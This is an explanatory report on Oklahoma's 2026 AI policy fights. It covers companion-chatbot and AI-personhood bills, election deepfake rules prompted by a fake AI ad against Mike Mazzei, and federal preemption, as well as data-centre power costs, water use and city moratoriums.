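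Outside the Legislature, the researcher Madeline Mitchell argued in Oklahoma Business Voice's *Mitchell warns AI‑chatbot bills could disrupt Oklahoma business, raise legal risks* (2026) that HB 3544 could chill speech, burden companies and limit access to widely used tools. The exclusions for general assistants, search engines and customer service address part of her objection. Voters were more divided than their representatives. In the March poll, 32% supported limits on humanlike chatbots that minors can use and 30% opposed them, a statistical tie in a poll of that size.

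HB 3546, another Maynard bill, would have denied AI systems legal personhood. The House passed it 94 to 2, but it stopped at the same point in the Senate as HB 3544. Maynard told the Kiowa County Press that he wanted to prevent companies from shifting blame onto AI, for example after a crash involving a self-driving car. But under the bill, a company could probably still argue that it took reasonable care or that a supplier was at fault.

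### Election deepfakes

In 2025, Representative Carl Newton, a Republican, proposed a ban on deepfakes of candidates or parties within 90 days of an election. The bill never got a committee hearing, according to HPPR. Newton and Senator Bill Coleman also sponsored SB 894, which would have allowed AI-generated political ads in the same 90 days if they carried a clear disclosure. It was waiting for a Senate floor vote in February 2026 but did not become law.

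HB 3299, by Representative Neil Hays, also a Republican, went further. It would have criminalized creating and distributing synthetic media of a person without written consent and with intent to cause emotional, financial, reputational or physical harm. Under the bill, a first offence carried up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. It became a felony if the financial harm exceeded $25,000 or the offender used the media for blackmail or similar threats. A separate rule required political ads to disclose synthetic images, with a penalty of a year in jail or a $2,500 fine.

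As HPPR describes them, the two rules conflict. An attack ad is meant to damage its target's reputation, so no target will consent to it in writing. Read literally, the consent rule would have made a deepfake attack ad a crime even if it carried the required label.

Two House committees approved the bill in February, but it never reached the floor. In Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma continues to lack substantial guardrails for using generative AI*, Hays said he had heard that the bill lacked the votes but had not learned what his colleagues disliked about it. He plans to try again in 2027. He thinks more legislators will support the idea once somebody has used a deepfake against them.

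### The Mazzei advertisement

In the spring, a political action committee called Make Oklahoma Great Again began attacking candidates for governor with AI-generated ads. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reports that the committee spent $3.8 million in the second quarter on ads against Mike Mazzei, a Republican. One ad accused Mazzei of voting to replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote and showed him hugging Hillary Clinton, a hug that never happened.

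Stitt wrote on X in May that the ad was "designed to deceive voters". He said he would seriously consider calling a special session to outlaw deceptive AI-generated content in elections if such tactics continued, and he repeated the idea on CNN on 8 June. Stitt was not neutral, since Mazzei had been his budget secretary and Attorney General Gentner Drummond, one of Mazzei's main rivals, had sued Stitt in May, alleging that he had worked with outside groups on ads against Drummond. But Stitt was right that the hug was fake and that no state rule required the ad to disclose this.

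His threat led to no law before the election. *AI in political advertising unregulated in Oklahoma* (Pryor, 2026), broadcast on KGOU on 18 September, reported that campaigns could still use AI without restriction.

The Oklahoma Ethics Commission, which enforces campaign finance rules, started work on its own rules for AI in political campaigns on 5 June. The chair, Justin Meek, wanted them to be "as stringent, limiting and prohibitive as possible" (Murphy and Bell, 2026, *Oklahoma ethics agency to consider regulating use of AI in political campaigns*). Another commissioner, Adam Weintraub, liked the idea of requiring disclosure. The staff compared other states' laws in August, and in September the commission discussed constitutional problems and how to proceed.

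By 13 November the commission had proposed a rule limiting synthetic media in politics and set a date for a public hearing (Ramos, *Oklahoma Ethics Commission sets public hearing date for proposed rules changes*, 2026). It was still considering disclosure rules on 4 December (Focal News, *Oklahoma Ethics Commission Weighs AI Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The Legislature can reject the commission's proposals, so whether the rules take effect depends on the 2027 session. Senator Julia Kirt, the Democratic minority leader, worries that even if they pass, the commission will lack the capacity to investigate violations.

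### Why a label is safer in court than a ban

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much false speech. A state that bans political deepfakes has to convince a judge that no milder measure, such as requiring a label, would work. In January 2026, a federal judge struck down a Hawaii law against misleading, digitally altered election content. Another federal judge had struck down a California ban in August 2025, but based that decision on federal rules for online platforms, so the ruling is less relevant to free speech.

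A disclosure rule lets the ad run and gives voters more information about it. Courts have often upheld similar requirements, such as the "paid for by" line on political ads. The Oklahoma Ethics Commission's *Regular Commission Meeting* (2026), a set of slides from August, reports that 31 states have laws on AI in campaigns and that 28 of them require disclosure.

If the commission requires a label whenever a campaign uses AI, the same words will appear on an ad with a fake hug and on one with a computer-generated sunset, and viewers may learn to ignore them. A rule limited to material alterations would be more useful, but someone would have to define "material." A label that fills most of the screen would start to resemble a ban. The commission also has to decide how to treat parody. Make Oklahoma Great Again mocked another candidate, Charles McCall, with a deepfake parody of his own ad,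 in which he chopped a banana in half. An exemption for obvious parody might protect some of the deepfake, but would be hard to extend to the Mazzei hug.

### Trump's order and Congress

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband grants. Bedayn (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, notes that the order does not seek to override state laws on child safety or on how state governments buy and use AI.

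President Trump's AI order does not block states from enforcing their own AI rules, although OK Energy Today's *Trump AI Order Could Impact Oklahoma AI Laws* (2025) claimed that it does. An executive order instructs federal agencies. A state law gives way to the Constitution or to valid federal law, such as a statute passed by Congress, and a president can't create a statute by signing an order. To overturn an Oklahoma law, the federal task force would have to sue and persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or valid federal law.

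The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for the list, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). By June, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. It had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had published a draft bill. Leading members of both parties were heavily criticizing a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives.

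### What Oklahoma's officials want

Representative Daniel Pae, a Republican who co-sponsored HB 3544 and HB 3546, is the clearest opponent of the order. In Ponca City Now's *Trump's AI executive order sparks state-federal questions over regulation authority*, he said he "profoundly" disagreed with preempting the state's ability to govern AI and called states "laboratories of democracy".

Maynard sees less of a conflict. He told HPPR that his bills were compatible with the order because it exempts child protection and because none of them regulated businesses' use of AI. The first reason is good, but the second is doubtful, since HB 3544 would have fined companies that offered companion chatbots to minors.

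Stitt has called for state rules on campaign ads but has not addressed the wider argument about preemption. In late July he hosted the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Oklahoma City, where he said that "some kind of regulation" was needed, especially for political campaigns. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, who took over from him as chair at the meeting, agreed. Drummond promised in a debate that as governor he would pass legislation to ban "the manipulation of AI". Stitt and Drummond evidently think that states should be able to regulate election deepfakes, but their statements don't show whether they would support a federal law that preempted other AI rules.

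Kirt said in February that Oklahoma would have to act as long as Congress did not. KGOU reported that legislative leaders of both parties supported regulating AI but did not think a patchwork of state laws was the solution.

Oklahoma's US senators, James Lankford and Markwayne Mullin, have voted once on federal preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to keep states from regulating AI for years. The one vote against removal came from a North Carolina senator, so Lankford and Mullin both voted in favor. They could still support a federal law that replaced state rules with national ones.

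### Did the order stop Oklahoma's bills?

Federal pressure could stall state AI bills even without a lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found AI bills stuck in several Republican-led states under White House pressure. Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman who now runs an AI policy group, argued that a few powerful people, such as governors and speakers, were being intimidated into blocking them. MultiState reports that Virginia's legislators held back because they feared losing broadband money.

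Oklahoma's AI bills were already failing before the December 2025 order. HB 3835 died in 2024, and Newton's election bill got no hearing in 2025. After the order, the House passed all three of Maynard's bills, and Stitt signed SB 1734 and the privacy act. The order also exempts child safety, so it is an especially poor explanation for the failure of the chatbot bills.

Maynard gave a more mundane explanation, saying that he had to spend a lot of time teaching colleagues why the bills were needed and that "a lot of bills got caught up in the Senate this year". Hart Brown, an AI executive at the consulting firm Saxum, said that legislators were afraid of writing something wrong. The two chatbot bills may also have hindered each other. On 20 April, Hamilton replaced Seifried as the Senate author of HB 3544, and the next day he filed an amendment to replace its text, while his own bill was still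 moving through the House.

None of this fully explains why the Senate did not act on SB 1521 after 29 April, when it only had to agree to the House's changes. Senate leaders may have had the White House in mind. But in HPPR's and Oklahoma Voice's accounts of the session, no legislator publicly blamed the order, and it probably did less to stop the bills than the Legislature's own habits.

### The next governor

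Mazzei beat Drummond for the Republican nomination, then defeated the Democrat Cyndi Munson in the general election on 3 November 2026. He led by almost 70,000 votes with most precincts counted, according to *Mike Mazzei clears path to Oklahoma governor's mansion* (Siatkowski, Liese and colleagues, 2026). He runs an investment firm in Tulsa, served in the state Senate from 2004 to 2016 and had Trump's endorsement.

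Mazzei has said little about AI. During the campaign he told voters that "we all need to deal with it appropriately and respectfully" and that people should deal with the facts, but neither statement commits him to a policy. He has a personal reason to sign a bill on election deepfakes, and Trump's endorsement need not stop him, because White House officials say they support protections against deepfakes. However, they would prefer those rules to be federal, and Mazzei has not said whether he agrees.

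## Data-centre growth and the local moratoriums

Bills on deepfakes and chatbots met little opposition on the floor of either chamber. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, are the AI issue that has brought Oklahomans out to protest. The computers use electricity day and night and need water, fans or chillers to keep them cool. Stitt and the state's recruiters welcome these projects, but since March 2026 at least six cities and the Seminole Nation have paused some or all new ones.

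### What companies are building

Kate Franko, who runs public affairs for Google's Oklahoma data centres, said the state has the land, resources and workers the company looks for (Ponca City Now, *Google invests $9 billion to expand Oklahoma data centers*). The most important resource is electricity. Oklahoma has gas fields and wind farms and produces more energy than it uses. The 2023 task force advised using that surplus to attract AI firms. OG&E (2026), one of the state's two largest utilities, says its household rates are 34% below the national average. Data centres don't pay household rates, but the figure suggests that power is cheap.

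These are the main projects:

- Google is spending $9 billion over two years on a new campus in Stillwater and an expansion in Pryor, according to Google's own announcement. Its existing site there is its second largest in the world, as HPPR (2025) reported.
- Google is also building in Muskogee. OG&E will power three Google sites in Muskogee and Stillwater, whose demand should reach 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), within five years (KGOU's *Google, OG&E reach agreement to power planned data centers in Stillwater, Muskogee* (2026)).
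- In Sand Springs, near Tulsa, the council voted 6–1 in February 2026 to rezone 827 acres for another Google data centre, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported.
- Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, is building a data centre in east Tulsa that locals know as Project Anthem. Meta puts the investment at more than $1 billion, but its announcement did not give the site's power demand.
- Beltline Energy, a developer from Atlanta, plans a $1 billion, 500 MW data centre on the western edge of Oklahoma City. The neighbouring city of Yukon agreed to sell it 184.5 acres for $15.8 million, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center proposed in Yukon* (2025).

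OG&E delivers about 34.4 million megawatt-hours a year. A customer drawing 1,000 MW around the clock would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, about a quarter of that total. Google's three sites will probably use somewhat less, since data centres rarely run at their maximum. Still, few of OG&E's roughly 915,000 customers can affect its plans this much.

### Who pays for the power plants

The three elected members of the Oklahoma Corporation Commission decide what the big utilities may charge. When a utility builds or buys a power plant, the commission normally lets it recover the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over many years. This works well enough when everybody's demand grows slowly, but badly when one customer needs a whole power plant.

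Public Service Company of Oklahoma (PSO), a utility based in Tulsa, described such a customer in a September 2025 filing. According to OK Energy Today's *PSO seeks regulators' approval of $1.2 billion in energy projects* (2025), the unnamed company would eventually need more than 1,000 MW. PSO's largest customer until then had needed 130 MW. PSO called the growth in household demand "minor".

An earlier purchase gives an idea of the cost. In June 2025 the commission let PSO buy Green Country, a 795 MW gas plant in Jenks, and capped the amount PSO could recover at about $730 million, OKW News reported. PSO estimated that the purchase would add $7.19 a month to the average household's bill, falling to $6.47 in 2026 (OK Energy Today, *PSO wants CWIP approval from Corporation Commissioners*, 2025).

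Supplying 1,000 MW would take about 1.26 plants of that size, even with no reserve capacity. At the same price, they would cost $918 million. If PSO spread that cost in the same way, the average household would pay an extra $8 to $9 a month, or about $100 a year, to supply another customer.

This is a rough estimate. Green Country was 23 years old, and a new plant would probably cost more. But the new customer would also pay part of the bill and help pay for power lines that PSO already owns. For this reason, utilities claim that data centres could save other customers money. *Utilities contend data centers could lead to savings for ratepayers* (Bohnen, 2026) reported the claim in September. It is true only if the data centre pays more than it costs to serve.

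A large-load tariff is a separate set of prices and conditions for very large customers, meant to make them cover the cost of serving them. OG&E based the tariff it filed in June 2026 on its contract with Google. Under that contract, Google pays the full cost of connecting its sites to the grid and its "share" of the cost of generation. It also pays all contracted costs no matter how much electricity it uses, so if demand for AI slumps, Google can't leave OG&E's other customers with those costs.

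HB 2992, which Stitt signed on 11 May 2026, makes this approach compulsory. It covers new data centres, cryptocurrency mines and AI computing facilities that add 75 MW or more, according to the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Brad Boles, the bill's Republican author, told Lee (*Oklahoma bill pushes grid costs to data center companies*, 2026) that these facilities must pay for the new wires, substations and power plants they need. The House had passed an earlier version 92–2. Both utilities welcomed the law.

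A data centre might still close long before the plant that serves it wears out. PSO expects Green Country to run for another 30 years. If PSO were recovering the $730 million cost of such a plant evenly over that period and the data centre closed after ten years, about $490 million would remain. PSO would then have to find another large customer, collect an exit fee or ask its other customers to pay.

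### What the commission has decided

On the day Stitt signed HB 2992, the commission voted 2–1 to approve PSO's plan to spend $1.2 billion on two gas units, three battery systems and power from existing wind and gas plants. The commission said that large customers would "primarily" pay for the projects (KGOU's *PSO to invest $1.2 billion in new energy projects* (2026)), which leaves open whether households will pay part of the cost.

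Part of the dispute is over when customers start paying. A 2025 law, SB 998, requires the commission to let utilities charge for certain plants while building them. This reduces borrowing costs, but customers pay before a plant supplies any electricity and bear some of the risk that it never opens. The commission therefore barred PSO from charging early for the two gas units until a court settles a zoning dispute over their site, according to OK Energy Today's *Regulators support PSO's $1.2 billion in projects* (2026).

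Representative Tom Gann appealed against the order. AARP, which represents older Americans, and a group of industrial electricity users joined him on 29 May, arguing that SB 998 is unconstitutional (Oklahoma House of Representatives (2026)). Gann believes PSO is expanding to supply several data centres and a $4 billion aluminium smelter in Inola, his home town. The smelter alone would be a very large new customer for PSO.

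Data centres also don't explain most of what households pay now. In *Here's why Oklahoma electric bills are going up*, Eger (2026) reports that legislators and regulators consider them only one cause of the increases. Gann himself also complains about fuel charges and bonds from the 2021 winter storm. PSO asked for an increase of about $25 a month this year, and Attorney General Gentner Drummond negotiated it down to $2.45 (Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond, PSO reach settlement that slashes proposed rate increase for Oklahoma consumers* (2026)). *Oklahoma commissioners approve higher PSO rates for residents* (Hobbs, 2026) reports that the commission approved higher household rates in November.

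The Google contract is harder to judge because its terms are secret. The commission approved it, and in November three Republican representatives asked the state Supreme Court to overturn the approval (Focal News' *Oklahoma Lawmakers Sue Over Secret Google Data Center Power Deal* (2026)). They say ratepayers had no chance to intervene. Their concern about secrecy is valid whatever the court decides, because OG&E calls the contract a model for protecting its customers, but those customers can't check how it calculates Google's share.

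### Private power plants

A data centre can avoid the argument by generating its own electricity, an arrangement the industry calls "behind the meter". SB 480, a 2025 law by Republican Senator Grant Green, made this easier. A company that produces power for one customer and doesn't resell it to the public no longer counts as a public utility, so the Corporation Commission doesn't regulate it. Projects under the law must include some natural gas. Southwest Ledger's *New state law clears path for power plant and data center* reports that the law cleared the way for a power plant and data centre in Chickasha.

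Most companies still prefer the grid. A power plant is expensive and takes years to build, and the grid is probably more reliable. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told News From The States that he doubts any data-centre company wants to be in the power business too. Private plants would protect other customers from higher electricity bills, but neighbours would have the noise and exhaust of a gas plant as well as a data centre.

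### Water and noise

Evaporating water is often the cheapest way to cool a data centre, but the water can't then be reused. SB 259, a new law, bans data centres from evaporating groundwater for cooling and requires water permit holders to report their use every year (Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026)). The ban doesn't cover water from lakes and rivers, so a data centre on a city supply may fall outside it.

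Meta plans to use a closed-loop system that recirculates water at its Tulsa data centre, and expects to use no water for most of the year. It also promises to save more than 50 million gallons a year by giving local farmers better irrigation technology. Cheyenna Morgan, of the group Stop Data Colonialism, called Meta's water claims "a lie", according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Neither side has given enough evidence to settle the dispute. In its announcement, Meta gives a figure for the farmers' expected savings but not for the data centre's water use on hot days.

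Beltline wants to cool its computers with treated wastewater. Yukon's council voted 4–1 in January to create a class of industrial reclaimed water that would allow this (OK Energy Today's *Yukon City council approves another step toward data center* (2026)). Using wastewater would spare drinking water, but some residents still objected to the project.

Noise is mostly a zoning problem. Fans run all night, and backup generators need regular testing. Tulsa's zoning code classes data centres as light industry, a category for uses that aren't expected to bother the neighbours, Councillor Laura Bellis told The Frontier. That may be true of a small server building, but it is less likely to be true of Project Anthem, which covers 340 acres.

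### Jobs, taxes and secrecy

Stitt argues that Meta is paying its own way on Project Anthem and bringing investment. Meta expects the project to employ more than 1,000 construction workers at its peak and create about 100 permanent jobs, and it is spending more than $25 million on local roads, water lines and other infrastructure. Pryor's experience is stronger evidence than a forecast, because it has hosted Google for nearly two decades and its mayor, Zac Doyle, still welcomes the company's expansion.

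PartnerTulsa, the city's development arm, estimated that $800 million of construction would generate $3.3 billion in economic activity, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported. That is more than four dollars of activity for every dollar spent. The estimate looks far too high, especially since much of the money for a data centre goes to suppliers elsewhere.

Opponents point to the small number of permanent jobs. Project Anthem involves about $10 million of investment for each one. With so few employees, a data centre benefits its neighbours mainly through taxes on its land, buildings and equipment, so a property-tax exemption is a bigger concession than it would be for a factory with 2,000 workers. Tulsa's planning commission backed a tax-incentive plan for Project Anthem, according to Data Center Dynamics.

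Secrecy has probably hurt the developers as much as any of this. Construction of Project Anthem began early in 2026, but Meta did not confirm that it was behind the project until 21 April. Green said HB 2992 would stop deals "behind closed doors", but developers have up to 60 days after buying the land to notify the commission, the county and adjoining landowners. The rule also exempts land inside cities and industrial parks, so it would not have required Meta to disclose its plans in Tulsa.

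### The local pauses

A data-centre moratorium gives a city time to write rules before it has to decide on more applications. The main ones are:

- Tulsa's council voted unanimously on 25 March to stop issuing building permits for new data centres until the end of 2026, or until it adopts new zoning rules.
- Oklahoma City followed on 21 April, stopping both rezoning and permits. On 10 November it extended the pause through December 2027.
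- Edmond stopped taking applications on 9 June (Govly's *Consideration of Data Center Moratorium Until End of 2026* (2026)), and has since extended its pause through June 2027.
- Broken Arrow began a six-month pause on 15 June and voted unanimously on 16 November for six months more, as Potter (2026), in *Moratorium banning data center construction in Broken Arrow extended another six months*, reported.
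- Norman's council passed its own moratorium in late June (France (2026), in *Norman City Council enacts data center moratorium*).

Smaller places have acted too. *Oklahoma Moratoria* (2026), a public dataset, shows that Pawhuska imposed a pause after someone proposed turning an empty warehouse near an elementary school into an 8–10 MW AI data centre. HB 2992 would not apply to a project that small. The Seminole Nation went furthest, banning even discussions of data centres after a startup asked it to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

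The moratoriums in the state's two largest cities have stopped less development than the term suggests. Tulsa exempted the first phase of Project Anthem and a pending request to rezone 375 acres for its second phase. City staff had recommended refusing that request, and the developer withdrew it before the planning commission's vote on 1 April.

In May, Oklahoma City exempted two more named sites and every data centre under 75 MW. Officials wanted to let smaller businesses expand their own facilities, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council's data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism*. Exempt projects still need the usual zoning and permits. A general limit is easier to defend than a list of favoured sites, but 75 MW is enough for about 50,000 households at PSO's average of 1,100 kilowatt-hours a month.

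Beltline's project is well above that limit, but its rezoning request predated the moratorium. The city's planning commission had approved the rezoning 7–0 by January (OK Energy Today's *Data center wins rezoning approval from OKC planning board* (2026)). When the council passed the moratorium in April, it exempted two pending rezoning requests. It approved Beltline's a few weeks before the November extension, according to KTOK's *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026). It's fair to judge an application under the rules in force when the developer filed it, and refusing might have invited a lawsuit. But Oklahoma City therefore approved a 500 MW data centre while it was still studying how large data centres affect a city.

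Planning Director Geoff Butler said in a press statement that Oklahoma City's staff will work with a consultant to create a separate zoning category for data centres (quoted in Fieldcamp, 2026, *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027*). Tulsa is closer to finishing its rules, which councillors expect to adopt by 31 March 2027. Its planners are working on where data centres may go and how far they must be from homes. On 2 December, Tomlinson (2026) reported in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027* that the council was likely to extend its pause but had not yet done so.

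### Could the state overrule the cities?

The Legislature could probably override city moratoriums on data centres. Oklahoma's larger cities have charters that give them control of purely local affairs, but state law prevails on matters of statewide concern, and the electricity supply could well count as one. In 2015 the Legislature set a precedent by barring cities from banning oil and gas drilling, while letting them keep reasonable rules on issues such as noise, traffic and distance from homes.

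The state has not done this for data centres, and HB 2992 does not change zoning. When the Corporation Commission approved PSO's gas units, it accepted that PSO could not build them without local zoning approval.

Legislators don't seem eager to fight the cities. One 2026 bill, SB 1488, would instead have paused data centres above 100 MW across the state until November 2029. It did not become law, and most of the year's other data-centre bills died in committee (Foley & Lardner's *Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature* (2026)). On 29 September, nearly a dozen House members held a study where developers, environmental agencies, local officials and residents spoke. Murphy's *'Not enough data or expertise'* (2026) described the legislators as still weighing how to regulate the industry.

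If the Legislature steps in, a law like the one on drilling would be the obvious compromise. Tulsa's planned rules on location and distance from homes could survive such a law, but a moratorium that a city keeps extending might not. The Seminole Nation is in a stronger position than any city because it is a sovereign government, so the Legislature can't simply repeal its resolution.
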